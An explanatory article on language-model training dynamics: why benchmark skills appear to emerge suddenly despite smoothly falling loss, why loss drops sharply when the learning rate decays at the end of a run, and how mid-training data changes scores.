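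## Why can a smooth fall in loss bring a sudden rise in skill?

The loss falls whenever the model gives a little more probability to the correct next token, but most benchmarks count only complete correct answers. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its score barely changes, then gain most of its score in a short stretch of training. This explains many of the reported sudden jumps. Others seem to involve a real threshold or luck in the choice of random seed, and even a jump with a known cause can be hard to forecast.

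### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Researchers call such a jump emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have but smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

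GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge how a word is used in a sentence. This result misled GPT-3's developers, who suspected that the network design or the training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much training compute, later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues also looked at six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They found that loss on the correct answers fell as model size increased, even among small models whose scores stayed flat, so the models were improving in a way the scores did not show. But they wrote that this did not explain the jumps in score or let anyone predict the model size at which one would occur.

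### Thirty tokens, all correct

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test accepts only answers in which all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

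accuracy = *p*^*L*

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 9 | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. Raising its accuracy per step from 0.70 to 0.90 removes two-thirds of the errors but lifts its score only from near zero to 4%. A further rise to 0.99 lifts the score to 74%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 would most likely score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

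The three researchers acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the formula reproduces the published curves quite well. They tested it on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the researchers instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

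They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench and found that over 92% appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict metric.

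This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, where answers are several tokens long, but less convincing as a general account. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Why a smooth curve may still be hard to forecast

A metric that gives partial credit shows that the model was improving all along, but developers still need to know how often the whole answer will be right, because a program with three wrong tokens is of little use to someone who asked for a working one. To forecast that, they have to predict *p* and convert it into a score for the whole answer, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If they forecast a *p* of 0.95 and the true value is between 0.94 and 0.96, the score could be anywhere from 16% to 29%. The scaling law for loss doesn't give them *p*, because it predicts an average over all kinds of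 text, and the tokens of a particular answer may improve faster or more slowly than that average.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast too, even though an answer can be a single token long. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how such a test turns probabilities into a score. The testing software compares only the probabilities the model gives the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure.

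Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.10 but a tempting wrong one 0.12. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is much lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.9.

The team measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks, calculating for each question how closely the result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the team measured the correct answer's probability relative only to the other listed options, and it fell further when they marked answers simply as right or wrong. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed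 out LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the correlation.

These correlations are for single questions, and averaging over a whole benchmark cancels some of the noise. Still, the result explains why switching to a continuous metric isn't enough to make scores predictable. The team suggests that developers might forecast these scores better if they also fitted scaling laws to the probabilities of the wrong options.

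### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained under a gentler metric, so harsh scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whether small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time.

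On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On the two exams, the probability the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, by giving each of the four options 25% instead of favouring one at random.

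The threshold applies within a single run as well as between models. Du and colleagues saved checkpoints of their three longest runs about every 43 billion tokens, and on these four benchmarks each run's scores stayed flat before they began to climb. A model that reaches the threshold late in training will seem to acquire the ability late, even though its loss has been falling throughout.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that vocabulary. Another developer would have to find their own threshold by training a model that crosses it. They could then use the scaling law for loss to estimate when a new run will reach that threshold, but they could not use it to foresee a threshold that no model has crossed yet.

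It is less clear why these four benchmarks have a threshold. Du and colleagues guess that they are harder. Microsoft AI cites their work for a different idea, that models learn to interpret and answer multiple-choice questions only at a surprisingly large scale. That probably isn't the full explanation, because GSM8K is not multiple choice, and scores on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, rose from the start.

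### How often scores follow a formula

Thresholds would be a minor nuisance if most benchmarks behaved predictably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how many do. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether the scores followed a simple curve:

score = *a*·e^(*cx*) + *b*

Here *x* is the loss on held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed the formula closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

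The relationship between loss and skill also depends on which held-out text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, both groups of models lay on the same curve of accuracy against loss when loss was measured on text from C4. When loss was measured on program code instead, C4 looked like much better training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of held-out text reversed which collection looked better.

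A task may have a clean curve in one laboratory but not in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a scaling law in a separate project, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, seemed to follow no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend was visible across the wider range in Gadre's experiments.

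The BoolQ case suggests that some of the irregularity comes from limited data and might disappear with better experiments. Lourie and colleagues allow for this possibility and describe their result as a finding about current practice. All their data came from two projects. The 39% figure also refers to individual tasks. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's team had claimed that individual tasks could be hard to predict but that an average over dozens of them showed a clearer trend.

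*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that pre-training loss seems to correspond reliably to ability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even when the model's size, settings, architecture or tokenizer change. This relationship is useful for comparing designs but less useful late in training, when developers change the data on purpose.

### The same recipe with different seeds

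Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers at each size, differing only in their random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two separate groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

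To see how this can create a jump, suppose that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four increasing sizes. Average performance rises steadily, but someone who trains one model of each size is most likely to see two failures followed by two successes, and will report that the ability emerged at the third size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs changed gradually. There was also a real threshold at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. No model with fewer layers ever succeeded.

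Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so the team approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a small open model with half a billion weights, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

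The copies also split into groups when the team measured their loss on the MMLU answers, so harsh scoring did not cause the split. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single, smooth peak, so the split was not visible there.

In a third experiment, on grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers scored around 70% on new sentences and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut.

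Nobody has trained 80 copies of a frontier model, so we don't know how much luck matters at that scale. In these experiments, larger models usually succeeded more reliably, which suggests that luck matters less for abilities well within a model's reach. An ability at the edge of what the model can learn may still depend on the seed, so Lambert's talk of "a really lucky model" is at least plausible. A forecast for such an ability would need to include both the chance that a run succeeds and the score to expect if it does.

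### Forecasting the score from compute

Forecasts of benchmark scores usually take two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. Developers predict a loss from compute, often the loss on the benchmark's own questions, and then predict the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss. Their team at Apple fitted the score directly to compute:

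−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

*C* is compute, and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Each benchmark has its own *A* and *α*.

If *α* is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log *Q* by 0.63. Accuracy that starts at 5% would rise to 15%, then 30%, 47% and 62%, so the formula allows for a slow start and a steeper middle. It is also consistent with the 30-token example, in which −log of the accuracy is exactly 30 times the loss per token. If that loss falls towards zero as a power law, so does −log *Q*. Krajewski and colleagues present the formula only as one that fits, without claiming a mechanism.

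They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. After fitting the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, they predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest for any benchmark was 5.6, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method's average error was 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method averaged 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes the two-step method's larger errors to its second step, which amplifies mistakes from the first.

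This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable under certain conditions, most of which the team states. The training data have to stay the same. When the team trained on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance. The main version of the formula assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to weights. All the models were conventional Transformers trained with one recipe, and none used mixtures of experts. The team also warns that further pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training can change the scores, so the formula does not cover mid-training or post-training.

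Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted the formula, because those results were too noisy. If an ability has yet to emerge, every available run is near chance, so there is nothing to fit. The method can therefore predict how an improvement will continue once it has begun, but it is poorly suited to predicting when one will begin. This also helps reconcile the result with the 39% that Lourie and colleagues found, since their 46 tasks included some that showed no trend or a sudden jump.

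The forecasts also have to be based on models fairly close in compute to the target. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on a benchmark where models write out their answers, forecasts were useful only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error levelled off at about 10% of the predicted quantity, the negative logarithm of the pass rate. According to Krajewski and colleagues, however, OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale, even though the average did.

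### Why Microsoft AI steers by loss

Microsoft AI largely avoids the conversion problem during pre-training by relying on loss instead of accuracy. It measures loss on texts that resemble the work it wants the model to do, such as worked solutions to graduate-level science problems, code from private projects, and past conversations between people and AI systems. At each token, the model is given the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't affect later ones, so the steep curve from the 30-token example does not arise.

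Accuracy also depends heavily on details that have little to do with ability. One programming benchmark uses two conventions for line breaks in the same prompt, and how a model responds to the inconsistency can depend on small formatting differences in its training data. Microsoft AI found many such effects in its experiments and says they misled experienced researchers as well as new ones. A little data late in training can therefore raise a model's score by teaching it the test's format.

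The other reasons are practical. Many difficult benchmarks require long written answers, and some need a second model to grade them, whereas calculating the loss on an existing text is quick and takes little compute. A good question-and-answer test takes several rounds of work with experts, but almost any relevant text can be the starting point for a loss test. Public benchmarks also leak into training data, particularly through GitHub. The company found that data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, which it attributes to such leaks. It now relies on private tests that it is confident do not appear elsewhere on the web.

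Measuring loss on worked solutions brings the average loss closer to the loss on the tokens that matter. But researchers still have to choose the texts and how much weight to give each subject, and Lourie and colleagues showed that changing the held-out text can change which training data look best. A model with a low loss on a worked solution also may not have been able to find that solution unaided, because the test supplies every earlier step.

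Microsoft AI writes that finding the metrics during pre-training that best predict later performance "remains a fundamental open challenge". Some effects, such as those of its choice of final learning rate, appear only after reinforcement learning, so a test of the base model can't detect them.

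## Why does loss drop sharply when the learning rate is lowered at the end?

A high learning rate makes a model's weights fluctuate, which adds to the loss. When developers lower the rate at the end of a run, the fluctuations shrink, and the loss can fall further in the last tenth of training than in the four tenths before it. So the loss in the middle of a run can be a misleading guide to the final loss, even though Microsoft AI trusts loss more than benchmark scores.

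### A constant rate, then a quick decay

A learning-rate schedule fixes the rate for every step. Nearly all schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from almost nothing to its peak, typically over 1 to 5% of the steps according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For years, most developers then lowered it along half a cosine wave:

rate at step *t* = ½ · peak · (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

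*T* is the planned number of steps. The rate changes little at first, falls fastest halfway through and levels off near zero, although many developers stopped the decay at a tenth of the peak rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) traces the popularity of this curve to a series of influential DeepMind papers. In the *ScheduleFree+* comparison, a straight-line decay did as well or better.

The drawback of the cosine schedule is that the developer has to choose *T* in advance. If the run stops early, the rate is still high, and by the time it reaches *T*, the rate is almost zero, too low for further training to do much. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) popularised an alternative called warmup-stable-decay (WSD). After the warmup, the rate stays at its peak for most of the run, then falls in a short final phase.

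The MiniCPM team, from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest, tested WSD on models with 36 million weights. The loss declined slowly while the learning rate was constant and fell sharply as soon as the decay began, ending level with or below that of a run of the same length with a cosine schedule. A decay over the last 10% of the tokens gave the full benefit, but 2.5% was too short. The two MiniCPM models, with 1.2 and 2.4 billion weights, showed the same sharp drop after about a trillion tokens at a constant rate.

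Because nothing before the decay depends on the length of the run, a developer can save a checkpoint, decay a copy of it to get a finished model, and continue training the original. Fitting scaling laws therefore takes much less compute. A cosine schedule requires a separate full run for every combination of model size and amount of data, while WSD requires only one long run per model size, plus a short decay for each amount of data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* now calls WSD the emerging standard for pre-training, usually with the decay in the last 10 to 20% of steps.

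Hu and colleagues also found that the weights changed much less during the decay, when the loss fell fast, than before it, when the loss hardly moved. This would not happen if the model were simply learning faster at the end.

### Across the valley and along the river

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop by comparing the loss to the height of the ground in a river valley. Each position in the valley represents a possible setting of the model's weights. The valley has steep sides, and its floor slopes gently down along the river. Following the river lowers the loss in the long run, but each training step computes its gradient from one batch of text, and the random error in that gradient keeps pushing the model up the valley sides.

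The height at which it settles is easy to work out for a single direction across the valley. Let *x* be the distance from the river and let the loss there be ½*hx*², where *h* is the curvature, or the steepness of the sides. The true gradient is *hx*, and the batch adds an error with variance σ². With learning rate η, one step gives

new *x* = (1 − η*h*) · *x* − η · error

The step pulls the model towards the river by a fraction η*h* of the distance and then kicks it in a random direction. After a while, pull and kicks balance. The variance of *x*, written *V*, then stays the same from one step to the next:

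*V* = (1 − η*h*)² · *V* + η²σ²

Solving for *V* and multiplying by ½*h* gives the average excess loss:

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − η*h*))

If *h* and σ are both 1, a learning rate of 0.4 gives an excess loss of 0.125, which further training at that rate does not remove. Cutting the rate to 0.04 gradually lowers the excess to about 0.010. It is 0.061 after ten steps, 0.020 after 30 and 0.012 after 50, which suggests why a decay can be too short.

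Hu and colleagues also found that, in a language model with 200 million weights, successive gradients mostly pointed in the same direction once the decay had begun. The example fits this finding. At a constant rate, an overshoot in one step tends to be corrected in the next, so successive gradients in the example point in opposite directions on average, but they point the same way while the model is settling.

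Now add the river. Suppose its slope is so gentle that each step lowers the loss by only 0.0001 times the learning rate. Starting from the valley floor, four runs then compare as follows:

| Run | Change in loss along the river | Excess on the slope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at 0.4 | −0.040 | +0.125 | +0.085 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.04 | −0.004 | +0.010 | +0.006 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.4, then 100 at 0.04 | −0.040 | +0.010 | −0.030 |
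| 1,100 steps at 0.04 | −0.004 | +0.010 | +0.006 |

After 1,000 steps, the run with the high learning rate has a much higher loss than the other run, although it has travelled ten times as far along the river. After another hundred steps at a lowered rate, its loss is clearly lower. Those last steps add almost no distance, but they let the model settle, so the loss now reflects the progress it had already made.

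Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which progress along the river depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far and the excess is proportional to the current rate. (Their constant is twice the one above at low rates, which doesn't affect the argument.) The proof for noisy training assumes that the river is straight, that errors occur only across the valley, and that training uses plain gradient descent rather than the more complex optimisers developers use.

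### Looking for the valley in real models

To test whether a language model's loss is shaped like a valley, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and blended the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions. When the checkpoints were taken after 20 and 25 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, the blends had lower loss than either checkpoint, as they would if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. When the learning rate had decayed between the two checkpoints, the loss fell smoothly as the blend shifted from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

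Wen and colleagues also propose a reason for the valley. Some next tokens are nearly certain, such as the end of a well-known fact, and others are open, such as whatever follows "I am". When the next token is nearly certain, a large step in the right direction only makes the model more confident. When it is open, the model has to balance several probabilities, and a large step can easily make them less accurate. They proved that, in an artificial language of cities and their residents' names, the steepness of the loss for a city equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. If 95% of residents share one name and the rest share another, the steepness is about 0.1. With ten equally common names, it is 0.9.

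When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, the decay helped most in cities with varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388 between the gain and the variety. In cities where nearly everyone had the same name, the decayed model was slightly worse than one trained at a constant learning rate. Perhaps a model learns facts while the learning rate is high, then learns how likely each alternative is during the decay. But this is the least certain part of the explanation, because the correlation is modest and the language is a toy.

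Raising the rate again is a stronger test of the idea that decay only lets the model settle. If that is right, a decayed model should be able to return to a high rate without lasting harm. Wen and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights this way, decaying the rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens and returning it to its peak after the first two decays. At all three points, the loss was within 0.006 of the loss from a separate cosine run tuned for that length. When they repeated a full cosine schedule instead, the loss of a model with 600 million weights was about 0.04 higher. They suspect that long stretches at a low rate make a model less fit for further training, but the valley picture does not explain such damage well.

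### Formulas that predict the drop

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a scaling law that covers every step of a run and takes the schedule into account:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *S*₁^(−α) − *C* · *S*₂

*S*₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, which corresponds to distance along the river. *S*₂, the annealing area, grows as the rate falls. It responds with a delay, because Tissue and colleagues had seen the loss keep falling for a while after they started to raise the rate again. At each step they compute a running quantity *m* and add it to *S*₂:

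new *m* = λ · old *m* + (previous rate − current rate)

With λ at 0.999, a cut in the rate takes a few thousand steps to have its full effect.

They fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps on a model with 594 million weights, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine. The result was *L* = 2.628 + 0.429 · *S*₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 · *S*₂. They then used it to predict runs of 60,000 steps under schedules it had not been fitted to, with an average error of about 0.2%. For a peak rate of 0.0002, the fitted formula gives these values:

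| Schedule over 60,000 steps | *S*₁ at the end | *S*₂ at the end | Loss after 90% | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12.0 | 0 | 2.744 | 2.737 |
| Cosine, down to zero | 6.0 | 0.20 | 2.709 | 2.706 |
| Constant, then straight down to zero over the last 10% | 11.4 | 0.17 | 2.744 | 2.672 |

In the final phase of the WSD run, the loss falls by 0.072, of which 0.069 comes from the annealing term and only 0.003 from further travel along the river. Annealing lowers the loss slightly more in the cosine run, by about 0.082 in total, but nearly half of that reduction has occurred by the middle of the run and almost all of it by 90%. The cosine curve has no sharp drop because the gain from annealing is spread over the whole run and mixed with ordinary learning.

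The comparison in the table favors WSD because both schedules have the same peak learning rate, and a cosine schedule spends much of its time far below that peak. When developers tune the peak separately for each schedule, the best peak for the cosine is about twice as high, and the two schedules reach roughly the same final loss.

An average error of 0.2% is about 0.005 here, which is small compared with the drop in loss. Tissue and colleagues also ran a riskier test of the formula. Earlier work had recommended a decay that falls steeply at first and then flattens, whatever its length. The formula predicted that this shape would work better for a decay over the last 10% of steps, but that a cosine-shaped decay would work better over the last 50%. New training runs confirmed both predictions.

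In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) cut the learning rate abruptly from 0.0003 to 0.00009 in one experiment. The resulting gain grew quickly at first, then more and more slowly, to around 0.09. In the one-dimensional example the excess would fade exponentially, but here a power law fitted better. Their theoretical analysis suggests this is because a model has many directions across the valley with different curvatures, and it settles quickly in the steep ones and slowly in the shallow ones. The sum of many exponential curves with different speeds can look like a power law.

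Their formula therefore gives each cut in the rate its own slowly growing effect:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *S*₁^(−α) − *B* · Σ (cut at step *k*) · (1 − (1 + *C* · η*ₖ*^(−γ) · *Sₖ*)^(−β))

η*ₖ* is the rate after the cut, and *Sₖ* is the sum of the rates since then. Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three runs and tested it on other schedules, including WSD and runs three times as long. For models of 25 to 400 million weights, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for Tissue and colleagues' formula on the same runs. When they searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, they arrived at a constant rate followed by a decay, and it slightly outperformed both the cosine and tuned versions of WSD on the 400-million-weight model.

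These models are small, although Tissue and colleagues also fitted the published loss curve of BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. More recently, *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) added the annealing area to a law for models that handle both images and text, and the law's predictions closely matched the losses of runs left out of the fit. For text, the gain from decay grew with model size, as Tissue and colleagues had found, but for image captions it did not.

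### Does the explanation need a river?

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) obtained the same drop without using the river picture. They used an upper limit on the loss for convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl, possibly with sharp creases. One part of the limit shrinks as the sum of the learning rates grows. The other depends on the size of the gradients, which stays large when the gradients are noisy. With a constant learning rate, the limit includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and a final decay removes this factor.

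The theoretical limit drops suddenly when the learning rate begins to decay, much like the measured loss of a language model with 210 million weights. It also correctly implies that a cosine schedule needs about twice the peak learning rate of WSD. Schaipp and colleagues compare the shapes of the curves, so their result has no forecasting error to compare with those of the fitted formulas. The agreement is surprising because the theory assumes a convex loss and plain gradient descent, whereas a language model's loss is not convex and the measured models were trained with an optimiser called AdamW.

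They offer this as a possibly much simpler explanation than the valley. But both accounts, like both fitted formulas, separate progress, which depends on the sum of the learning rates, from noise, which a lower rate reduces. This agreement is good support for the separation, but it also means we cannot tell from the drop alone whether there is a river. The blended checkpoints are better evidence for a valley, though they would look much the same in an ordinary noisy bowl.

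Some observations don't fully fit either account. Hu and colleagues found that the curvature along the model's path increased during the decay, while the worked example holds it fixed. Luo and colleagues suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the shape of the loss surface around the model, an effect their theory leaves out.

One possible reason to keep the rate high for so long comes from *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), which derives the best schedule for an idealised learning problem. The rate should start to fall immediately if the problem is easy, but if it is hard, meaning that the model needs a long time to pick up the useful signal, it is best to hold the highest stable rate for most of the run and decay late. The success of WSD would make sense if language were a hard problem in this sense.

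### Averaging instead of decaying

If the excess loss comes from random jumps around the river, averaging several positions should cancel much of it. In the one-dimensional example, ten checkpoints saved 20 steps apart at a learning rate of 0.4 are almost independent. Averaging them cuts the excess loss from 0.125 to about 0.0125, close to the 0.010 achieved by decaying the learning rate. However, the average lies about 90 steps behind the newest checkpoint along the river, which adds roughly 0.004 to the loss.

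Averaging a model's weights over its last steps approximates lowering the learning rate in a straight line. Suppose a developer averages the weights saved after each of the last 100 steps. The first of those 100 updates is present in every checkpoint, so it counts fully, while the last is present in only one, so it counts for a hundredth. A learning rate that falls in a straight line scales the updates in the same pattern. The match is approximate because a model trained with a falling rate would have had different weights along the way, and so different gradients. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection into a method for converting various decay schedules into coefficients for averaging checkpoints.

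The most detailed tests come from ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers mixture-of-experts models trained at a constant learning rate. Merging checkpoints raised the score of a model with 13 billion weights from 31.1 to 36.6 on the programming test HumanEval, and the score of a model with 100 billion weights from 54.3 to 61.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the models solved just nine and twelve more problems, respectively, but scores on other benchmarks mostly improved too.

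ByteDance also compared merging with decay directly. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the team split the 13-billion-weight model's training into two branches and trained each for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one with a decaying one. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch scored well above both unmerged branches early on, and were about level with the decayed model later.

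The best spacing between checkpoints was about 8 billion tokens for this model and 80 billion for the one with 100 billion weights. At the end of training, merging 15 checkpoints gave a score nearly one point higher than merging three. But after only 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints 16 billion tokens apart was worse than not merging. The oldest checkpoints were saved when the weights were still changing fast, so the average lagged too far behind the current weights.

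Starting the next training stage from a merged model lowered the loss slightly at first, but the difference soon disappeared and overall scores ended up the same. This is what one would expect if merging removes noise without adding progress.

Nvidia used merging on a much larger scale during the 25-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It merged recent checkpoints over three different windows and took the best result as its estimate of the model's quality, which will overstate the benefit a little. The advantage over single checkpoints narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, as it should if merging and lowering the learning rate remove the same noise. The final base model was still a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens.

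### Reading a run before it ends

In the table of predicted losses, the WSD run's loss is 0.035 higher than the cosine run's after 90% of training but 0.034 lower at the end, so a developer comparing them at 90% would pick the wrong one. Lowering the learning rate partway through a run can also look like an improvement, because the loss will drop within a few thousand steps even if the model then makes slower progress and ends up worse. Runs can be compared fairly by their loss curves only if their learning rates have been similar for a while before the point of comparison.

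Even that precaution occasionally fails. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared warmups of different lengths at a constant rate and then decayed each run over 5,000 steps. The ranking mostly stayed the same, but at higher peak rates and intermediate points in training, longer warmups ranked higher after the decay than before it.

A developer can check how good a model already is by decaying the learning rate on a copy. This is reliable but adds about a tenth to the compute used up to that point. Merging recent checkpoints takes almost no extra compute and gives a similar answer, except early in training. A fitted formula takes even less, but it applies only to the recipe and data it was fitted on. None of these methods corrects for bad timing. In one of Wen and colleagues' runs, starting the decay just after a spike in the loss left the final loss 0.02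 higher, enough to make a comparison between recipes unreliable. They advise waiting until the loss has recovered or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike.

The lowest loss may also be the wrong target, since Microsoft AI got better results after reinforcement learning by decaying the learning rate less. When a developer switches to better data just as the decay begins, as the MiniCPM team did, the size of the drop no longer shows how much the lower learning rate contributed.

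## Why can a little data late in training change the scores so much?

The last 1% or so of a model's training text can nearly triple its score on a mathematics test. The 7-billion-weight model in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 24.1% of the word problems in GSM8K after pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, and 67.5% after mid-training on 50 billion more. Most of that gain came from text that resembled the test, and very little came from the falling learning rate. It is therefore hard to tell how much new mathematics the model learned and how much it just got better at showing what it already knew.

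### What goes into the last stage

About 95% of OLMo 2's pre-training text came from the web, and under 1% came from collections of mathematics. For the 7-billion-weight model's mid-training, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 47% filtered web text, 21% mathematics and 17% FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The rest was academic papers, Wikipedia, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Other language models had written much of the mathematics.

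Developers save such data for the end mainly because it is scarce. The mathematics collection had only 10.7 billion tokens, so it would have been about 0.3% of the text if spread over all of pre-training. Keeping it at 21% throughout would have meant repeating it nearly 80 times. Revising late data also takes less compute, because developers can go back to the same checkpoint and try another mixture. And many developers believe that a model best retains what it saw last, which is only partly true.

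*Olmo 3* (2025), on the next generation of the same family, describes a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens drawn from a new pool of about 2.2 trillion. One mathematics collection made up 10.7% of the mixture, FLAN 5% and a set of general reasoning examples almost 2%.

Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in mid-training. It filtered its existing collection to keep documents that were technically correct and analysed something instead of just stating facts. It also limited how often mid-training could repeat sources that the model seemed to have memorised. To find these sources, it compared two late checkpoints and calculated how much of the fall in loss on each source came from tokens that the model predicted with over 99% probability.

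### Testing one source at a time

Testing a single collection of text with a full mid-training run takes a lot of compute, so the OLMo 2 team used shorter runs called "microanneals". In each, they took a pre-trained checkpoint and trained it briefly on a mix of the collection and a similar amount of ordinary web text, while lowering the learning rate to zero. Nineteen of these runs used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full runs of 50 billion tokens each.

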